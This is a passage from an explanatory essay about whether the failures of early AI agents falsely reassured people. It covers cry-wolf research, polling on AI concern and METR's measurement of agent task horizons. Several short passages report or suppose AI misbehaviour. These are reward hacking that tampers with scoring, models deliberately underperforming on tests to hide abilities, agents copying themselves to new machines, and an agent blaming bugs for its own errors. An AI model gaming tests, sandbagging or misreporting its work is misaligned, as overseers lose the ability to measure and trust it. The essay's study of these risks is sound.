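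Other studies found no effect. According to Trainor and colleagues, earlier research on hurricanes and floods, and some on tornadoes, mostly found that false alarms did not make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Most people who evacuate needlessly before one hurricane evacuate again before the next. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a study of the south-eastern United States, found that neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

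### What a good warning system looks like

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, controlled the false alarms by using a game. Students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised them each night, and the researchers varied how cautious its advice was. The last column of the table shows what a player who always followed the advice would have spent.

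| The computer advises salt when the chance of freezing is at least | Nights it advises salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The best possible advice was a false alarm on 29 of 45 nights. Anyone who judged the computer by how often it was "wrong" would have preferred the version in the bottom row, which costs the most because it misses 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

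Players trusted the advice less when it produced more false alarms, and they made the worst decisions with the most cautious computer. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which reduced false alarms slightly, made no significant difference to trust, to how often players followed the advice or to how well they decided. Telling players the chance of freezing along with the advice helped much more. Those who saw the number made better decisions and followed the advice more often, perhaps because a warm night after a 25% forecast doesn't feel like a mistake. Experimenters using a similar game found that unqualified recommendations to take precautions are more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, because they sound more certain than they are.

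This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to be open about uncertainty, but people can take a low probability as a reason to do nothing. In an earlier version of the road game, when the chance of freezing was only just high enough to justify salting, players who saw the probability salted less often than players who didn't. Some campaigners similarly complain that governments won't act urgently on heavily hedged warnings about AI.

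The comparison with AI is loose. Tornado warnings name a place and a time, people get many of them, and within an hour or so it is clear whether a tornado came. Most of the AI warnings of 2023 had no date, so there was no deadline after which everyone could see that they had been false. That protects the people who made them from refutation, but it can also mean that some people never took the warnings seriously.

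### How much trust a warner should lose

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander tells a story about a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but the patient takes 100 mg and is fine. The doctor then advises against going higher, and the patient takes 250 mg, then 500 mg, and is fine each time. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. The doctor had said only that a dose might kill, not that any particular dose would.

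Alexander calculates this for a different example, the fear that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if the United States gave Ukraine more powerful arms. On one theory, each new weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear strike, and on the other, the chance is zero. Someone starts out thinking the two theories are equally likely, and three new weapons arrive without a strike. The probability of that outcome is 0.98³, or about 94%, under the first theory and 100% under the second, so the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%.

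The same calculation gives very different results for bolder warners. In each row of this table, a listener starts out thinking that a warner and a sceptic who says the chance is zero are equally likely to be right, and then three successive warnings come to nothing.

| Chance of disaster the warner gave each time | Chance that the warner is right, after three non-events |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% |
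| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

After three uneventful years, a listener should therefore trust someone who gave a 2% chance of disaster each year barely less than before, but should almost entirely stop believing someone who gave 90%. Most of the 2023 warnings about agents gave no number, but "harmless for now" belongs near the top of the table.

Alexander applies the argument to a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. Some opponents said safety advocates had shown themselves to be oversensitive by worrying about smaller models and then about somewhat larger ones, all of which turned out safe. Alexander sees this as the patient's reasoning. AI will presumably be able to help terrorists or break into important computer systems at some point, so it makes sense to check each new model, even though the first several checks will probably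 find nothing.

Alexander also limits the argument. Penny Panic, an invented character, announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. They win several times without doing so. Penny can't use the doctor's excuse, because a drug must become toxic at some dose and the chance of toxicity rises with the dose, but a coup doesn't become more likely with each election. If Penny claims a high chance every time, listeners should soon return to what they believed before they met her.

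So the defence works only for a danger that grows. Alexander argues that AI is such a danger, since it would be surprising if AI still couldn't do anything dangerous in 2500. That is hard to deny, but it is a claim about several centuries. Someone who thinks that agents built from language models are a dead end can accept it and still treat warnings about those agents like Penny's. The dispute then shifts from who has cried wolf to whether the agents are improving, which people can measure.

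A cautious warner is also almost impossible to discredit. If each warning is of a 2% chance of disaster, it would take 55 uneventful warnings to lower a listener's confidence in the warner from 50% to 25%. Grace doesn't want this to excuse alarmists who raise any number of alarms. She suggests keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them, instead of denouncing everyone whose fears don't come true.

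Her main argument is that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to stop one wolf. The villagers in the fable expect far fewer. The computer's many false alarms in LeClerc and Joslyn's game were justified for the same reason, although a frozen road there cost only five times as much as the salt.

One reader of Grace's argument objected that the neighbours have less to lose than the shepherd. The shepherd could lose his whole flock, so a twentieth false alarm may be worth it to him. For the neighbours, a wolf attack is perhaps only ten times as bad as the trouble of turning out, so it may be rational for them to stay in bed. Then nobody comes for the 21st alarm, even if there is a wolf. The objection is much weaker for extinction, since the neighbours would die too, but stronger for lesser harms from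 agents. If a company's agent might delete a customer's files, the customer stands to lose far more than the officials who would have to respond to each warning.

The fear of crying wolf can also silence people before anyone has stopped listening. Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. Grace suspects that some people who see real risks from AI keep quiet for this reason, to save the movement's credibility for a bigger danger. If she is right, the cry-wolf effect could do damage even if the public never lost any trust.

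### Whether Americans stopped worrying

If the 2023 warnings had made the public less receptive to warnings about AI, worry about AI should have fallen in the following years, or at least not recovered after new warnings. Opinion polls allow a rough check for the United States. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The figures come from its report *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

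| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern among Americans rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It has barely changed since, so the warnings in 2023 were not followed by a return to the 2022 level.

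Answers to a different question changed more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good falls from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rises to 39% in 2026. A temporary cry-wolf effect could produce this pattern, but so could two years of people getting used to chatbots and finding them useful. Neither explanation fits adults aged 18 to 29, among whom the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The early fall must have come entirely from older adults, and there is no obvious reason why they would have been more reassured by AutoGPT's failure than younger adults were.

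In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data because he distrusts results that depend on a single wording. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, although the wording did affect the results, since many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

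A poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, came closer to asking whether people still heed warnings. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults interviewed in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. These results suggest that the public has not dismissed the warnings.

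These polls measure worry about AI, though, not trust in the people who warn about it. Someone who fears losing their job can still dismiss warnings of extinction, and much of the worry is about work. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expect fewer job opportunities. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The same survey found that 49% of all respondents opposed new data centres in their area.

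Polls about human extinction are too inconsistent to show a trend. In spring 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned that AI might end the human race. More recently, YouGov asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race and found 14% very concerned and 41% concerned to some degree. Yet in a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 that Roser cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about a technology doing so, so views about AI alone can't explain the gap between 41% and 73%. The difference in wording between "will cause" and "could threaten" probably explains much of it.

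National averages can also hide a group that has stopped heeding warnings. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Republicans may have become more sceptical of the warnings, may never have believed them, or may be following their party's leaders. Even so, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and about as many Republicans as Democrats wanted it kept under human control.

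The people whose distrust would matter most are too few for such polls to find. Roose was describing people who follow AI closely, and the sceptics who told Ajeya Cotra that AI was too unreliable to matter soon were probably among them. If a few hundred legislative staff or a few thousand engineers had stopped listening after 2023, a sample of 2,140 adults would probably include none of them.

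## How fast agents' task horizons grew

How seriously to take warnings about agents depends largely on whether agents are improving. METR measures this with the task horizon, which it calls the time horizon. An agent's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

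### How METR measures a horizon

METR's researchers set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*:

1. Collect tasks that a computer can mark. The original suite had 170, nearly all to do with software, and they ranged from one second to 30 hours.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and time them. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much.
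3. Run each agent on each task about eight times, and record every run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

One of the three-second tasks is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, the agent has to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable attempts.

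The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve, which can be written as

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever β is. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β was close to 1, which makes the arithmetic easy. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 1 has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

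A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success is about even across tasks at its horizon, but it varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

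The person in the comparison is also new to the job. METR's testers had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they had never seen the project. When METR tried the same comparison on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what someone who knows the job well does in a day.

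The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. AutoGPT and BabyAGI failed at this kind of work, even when the individual steps were easy.

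### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR published results from its original suite of 170 tasks in March 2025 and moved to a suite of 228 in January 2026. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Zhao points out that the two suites are not independent checks on each other, because they share 155 tasks.

The table combines METR's published figures. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, discusses the result for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Ajeya Cotra wrote after leaving her grant-making job for METR, gives the result for Opus 4.6.

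| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | expanded |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | under 10 minutes | original |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | about 20 minutes | original |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | original |
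| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | expanded |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | expanded |

None of these figures is exact. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a later METR figure of about 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original suite. METR's paper lists OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, while the August 2025 results copied in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) list it at 92 minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. Changes of this size matter little because the series runs from seconds to hours.

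The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for anyone who needs a dependable agent. METR found it to be four to six times shorter, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Up to early 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, which doubled every 207 days. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

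METR estimated that agents' task horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Its researchers already suspected that growth had sped up, since o3 was well above the long-run trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's own estimate from 2024 models was 143 days. Estimates for a single year can easily differ by this much because only a few models set records each year.

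By November 2026, journalists were describing METR's graph as showing agents' task horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, horizons grow about eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they double every seven months.

### The slow year after GPT-4

Horizons grew unevenly. GPT-4's was four or five minutes in March 2023, and 14 months later GPT-4o's was still under 10. If horizons had doubled every seven months, GPT-4o's would have been between 16 and 20 minutes. So people who tried AutoGPT in April 2023 and found another agent nearly as useless a year later had some reason to think progress was slow.

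Treating those 14 months as the long-run rate would have been a mistake, but a hard one to avoid, because nobody published the long-run rate until March 2025, when METR released *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. To extend the series back before 2023, METR's researchers had to write 66 new tasks of 30 seconds or less, because the older models could do hardly anything longer.

With those measurements, the trend would already have been visible in spring 2023. The time horizon grew about 150-fold in 49 months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to five minutes for GPT-4. That is a little over seven doublings, or one about every seven months. Without this information, people in mid-2024 could only compare one disappointing agent with another. Someone who had it could have seen GPT-4o as a pause in a fast trend.

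Later growth was also hard to foresee during the pause because doubling a short horizon adds little time. Even if GPT-4's horizon had doubled on schedule by October 2023, agents would have gained only four or five minutes, and few users would have noticed. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by only slightly more than one doubling, but that added about seven hours in two and a half months.

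When METR published the trend, its researchers wrote that the best agents of the day could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. A reader could have taken this as confirmation that agents still didn't work, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was more than ten times GPT-4's.

### What the trend would have predicted

Suppose someone in March 2023 had known that GPT-4's horizon was four or five minutes and assumed that horizons would double every seven months. Over the 35 months to February 2026, they would have expected five doublings, a 32-fold increase. That predicts a horizon of 2 hours 8 minutes starting from four minutes, or 2 hours 40 minutes starting from five, but METR measured about 12 hours.

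| Assumption in March 2023 | Predicted horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Doubling every seven months | 2 to 3 hours |
| Doubling every 166 days, the fast end of METR's interval | 5½ to 7 hours |
| Measured, Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

A forecast that followed the trend would have been too low by a factor of about five, and one that assumed agents would not improve would have been too low by a factor of at least 140. Growth from four minutes to 12 hours in 35 months is about seven and a half doublings, or an average of one every 4.7 months, including the slow year.

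The measurement for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally. But even 5.3 hours is about twice what the seven-month trend predicts. If the true value were 5.3 hours, the average doubling time since GPT-4 would be about five and a half months.

The comparison is a little unfair to people in 2023, because it uses a growth rate that METR didn't calculate until two years later. But it shows how outdated an impression formed in April 2023 had become by February 2026. Even Cotra, who knew the trend well, made a forecast in January 2026 that looked much too low within two months.

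### Errors in the level and errors in the growth

Critics have found many problems with the measure, but not all of them affect the growth rate. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. METR's researchers were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. An error that affects only the longest tasks, however, distorts the growth rate, because only recent models have horizons that long.

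Estimates of how long the horizons are are less reliable than estimates of how fast they grew. Human times come from a few attempts per task, and METR leaves out the attempts that failed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for the uncertainty in these times. Counting the failed attempts made horizons 28% to 47% longer. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

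Even a tenfold error in METR's estimates of agents' task horizons would shift the date when agents can do a month of work by only one to two years. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings, so if all of METR's figures were ten times too high, agents would reach that horizon 23 months later than the trend suggests if horizons double every seven months, or 13 months later if they double every four.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the long tasks took less time than they would have taken an ordinary expert. The horizons of recent models would then be too short compared with those of older ones, and growth would have been faster than it looks.

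Other problems with long tasks could make growth look faster than it was. On the expanded suite, 31 tasks have an estimated length of eight hours or more, but only five of those estimates come from timing people. The rest are mostly educated guesses. If the guesses were all twice the true length, so that Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours while GPT-4's was still four minutes, the average doubling time would be 5.4 months instead of 4.7. That is still shorter than seven months.

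The suite also has too few long tasks. It had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours when METR tested Opus 4.6, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once an agent can solve most of the hardest tasks, the suite can no longer show how good the agent is. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For this reason, the model's row in the table is marked "at least" and should not be used to calculate a doubling time.

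Reward hacking can also inflate the figures. An agent hacks the reward when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, who can change the score of a suspicious run. Any hacks they miss make the measured horizon too long. If newer models cheat more often, or in ways that are harder to spot, some of the measured growth would come from cheating. Given METR's checks, cheating is unlikely to explain much of an increase of more than a hundredfold, but it could explain part of a recent jump.

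### Whether every doubling is equally hard

On a graph with a logarithmic scale, a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is as tall as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether such equal steps represent equal progress, using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks.

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be a curve, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models could do it. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold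 increases. Their curve was also better than METR's method at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 measures they used.

Models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are the most affected, and some of their horizons changed enough to fall outside METR's confidence intervals. Conclusions that depend on whether GPT-4's horizon was four minutes or eight are therefore risky.

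A tester who watched GPT-4 fail a half-hour task in 2023 might have thought that it needed to become many times better. This result means that GPT-4's ability was much closer to what the task required than the task's length suggests. Calculations of how errors compound over many steps point to the same possibility, but Nguyen and Fithian found it in the results of real agents.

When their paper plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the series was almost identical to METR's, so ability did grow slowly during the slow year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They also don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially. The later, harder tenfold step took only about a year. The horizon was about 20 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 and nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

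Nguyen and Fithian's finding is more of a problem for forecasts. They see no reason why tasks longer than today's should follow the same line. There could be another flat stretch, where horizons jump from 30 hours to 300 with little improvement in ability, or a steep one, where agents improve a lot but their horizons barely grow. Someone who saw horizons stall on a steep stretch could be falsely reassured in the same way as someone who gave up on agents in mid-2024.

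### Work that a computer can't mark

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes the tasks as unrealistic, and notes that people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

METR tested part of this objection early on. It scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These findings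 suggest that realism mostly affects how long horizons are rather than how fast they grow. But even the messier tasks in METR's suite could be scored automatically, so the test could not cover the messiest work.

There is good reason to suspect that growth is also slower on such work, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when a computer can't check the answers. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of AI ability and found it on three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up on skills that are harder to check.

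Time horizons may not work as a measure in some fields, because they assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak connection between human time and difficulty for AI on questions about videos and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a two-hour task is no harder for an agent than a ten-minute one, saying that the agent has a one-hour horizon means little.

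On 20 November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. It also warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

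One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation that METR could use to test other AI models. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Two data points a year apart aren't enough to tell whether the improvement is exponential, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

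METR's other recent work also emphasizes checkable tasks. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on its performance in a challenge to speed up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

The writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest case that the graph misleads people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how well AI does their employees' own tasks. METR had no reliable figures for the newest models, so Naam estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The estimated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's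 figure and 177 times Google's. The companies' figures must therefore have been about 12 and 9 minutes.

A gap that large is a reason to doubt that METR horizons describe office work, but it is less clear what it shows about the agents. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with a task's length, and Naam acknowledges the complaint that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Suppose that 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, and that on the others the agent follows METR's curve with a β of 1. To complete 80% of all tasks, the agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon would then be a sixteenth of its 50% horizon on possible tasks, instead of a quarter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a fourfold gap, but the actual gap is more than a hundredfold.

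Naam also argues that the growth is slower. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph had predicted. If that continues, the growth rate on checkable tasks will be a poor guide to the rate on real ones. But this slowdown covers only four months at one company, and the slow year after GPT-4 lasted longer and still turned out to be a poor guide to what came next.

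The evidence that task horizons grew quickly is strong for software tasks with checkable answers and much weaker for other tasks. It is still enough to show that the agents of 2023 were a poor guide to those of 2026, because AutoGPT also failed at short, self-contained tasks with clear instructions.

### Ability and danger

A longer horizon means an agent can do more, but whether it will do harm also depends on factors such as what people ask it to do, what it has access to, how well its safeguards work and whether it pursues goals that nobody intended. In its progress report, METR describes plans to study whether AI systems might take catastrophic actions in practice, separately from whether they are able to.

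A doubling of an agent's task horizon doesn't show that its risk has doubled, because the risk also depends on what the agent is allowed to do and how it is supervised. Deleting a company's database may take a person only a few seconds, so an agent with a short horizon could do serious damage this way if it had permission and made a bad decision. An agent that can do 12 hours of careful programming may be safe if it runs in a sealed environment and somebody checks its work.

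The horizon matters most for harms that require a long series of successful actions, such as an agent copying itself to new machines and earning the money to pay for them. Longer horizons weaken the protection that agents' incompetence gave people in 2023, but they don't show when that protection will end, partly because METR's tasks test programming and not, for instance, the ability to deceive a bank.

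At the 50% threshold, an agent can be too unreliable to be useful and still be dangerous. A customer won't want an assistant that ruins every second order, but a criminal who can easily try again may be content with an agent that usually fails. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In practice, repeated attempts help less than this, because agents tend to succeed or fail consistently at the same task. In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

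METR has also begun to study whether models deliberately do badly on tests. If a model hid its abilities, its measured horizon would be shorter than its real one, and people relying on the measurement would feel safer than they should.

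## The disappointing agents of 2025 and the reversal of 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. By the summer, many people who had tried the new agents were disappointed, and some forecasters expected advanced AI later than they had in January. Their reactions are a better test of false reassurance than the reactions of 2023, because METR had published its trend in March 2025, so anyone could compare a clumsy agent with earlier ones, and because several forecasters gave numerical forecasts both before and after agents improved.

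### The complaints

Steve Newman, a software developer who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, argued in April 2024 that the main question about GPT-5 would be whether it brought agents closer. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he found it far better than GPT-4, but wrote in his Second Thoughts post *GPT-5* (2025) that agentic AI seemed further off than it had 16 months earlier. By agentic AI he meant a system that can work on its own in the real world and pursue long-term goals flexibly, as AutoGPT had promised to do. Agents that only wrote software or booked flights fell well short of that.

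Part of his evidence came from a month in which Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model quickly found suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it also told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and set prices without checking what the goods cost. When an employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of its customers, the model announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 1 April it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

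That model was six months old by August, so Newman also looked at newer ones in AI Village, a project that sets leading models a shared goal and lets the public watch. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled for two weeks to set up an online shop and blamed software bugs for problems that were mostly caused by its own misplaced clicks. GPT-5 had five days, at three hours a day, to complete as many games as possible. It played Minesweeper about as well as someone clicking at random, and spent a day and a half making a score sheet and trying to share it.

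Newman had a better reason for thinking agents were far away than the failure of one agent. In 2024 he had listed memory, exploration, robust reasoning and creative insight as things agents lacked. Models had since improved on some of these but were now failing for reasons he hadn't listed, such as an inability to set priorities. Earlier models had been too weak for bad priorities to matter. Finding a new problem is a fair reason to expect agents to take longer to develop, but it doesn't show how long the problem will take to solve. Newman expected rapid progress to continue and concluded that robust real-world agents were "still years away".

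Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted on 1 January 2025 that agents would get endless hype but stay unreliable outside narrow uses. Seven months later, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) judged that this was coming true. He cited a bookkeeping test in which small errors compounded over a year of accounts, and a Carnegie Mellon benchmark on which agents failed some tasks up to 70% of the time. He also doubted that language models would ever be a good enough basis for agents, because he thought they mimicked the words people use about tasks without understanding the tasks.

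The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, thought agents had become impressive at programming but complained that nothing comparable had appeared for other work. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to build the digital employees that companies had promised.

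Marcus and Newport measured agents against what companies had promised. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the *Financial Times* that AI in 2025 would be able to do what a PhD student can. An agent can improve as fast as the trend predicts and still fall far short of that. Marcus and Newport therefore had strong evidence against the companies' forecasts, but much weaker evidence against the forecast that agents would keep improving.

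Neither of them was clearly reassured about risk. Marcus had argued since 2019 that AI lacked deep understanding, so the failures of 2025 confirmed a belief he already held. He also treated unreliability as a danger, reporting that attackers in a large test of agents' security got past even the best-defended system 1.45% of the time. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 48 independent attempts.

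Newport did give some risky advice. He hoped that in 2026 people would stop caring what AI might do and react to what it could already do. Someone who had followed this advice in 2025 would have avoided some bad predictions. But if agents' task horizons double every four months, a law that takes two years to write and pass will arrive when horizons are 64 times as long as they were when drafting began.

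### A decade of agents

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy explained why he expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. He used Claude and OpenAI's programming agent Codex every day and called them extremely impressive. But by an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern, and by that standard "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them.

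Patel asked why this would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy answered honestly that it was partly intuition, from about 15 years of watching predictions about AI succeed or fail. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade. Other people can check little of this reasoning.

Coacci (2025) opened a *Fortune* article about Karpathy's interview by addressing employees who feared losing their jobs to agents, and told them that one of the field's leading figures considered the technology far from perfect. This is the clearest example from 2025 of someone offering the failure of agents as reassurance, though there is no evidence of how many readers felt safer. The reassurance was weak even if Karpathy was right, because he expected agents to keep improving over the following decade, and a worker of 35 would be only 45 at the end of it.

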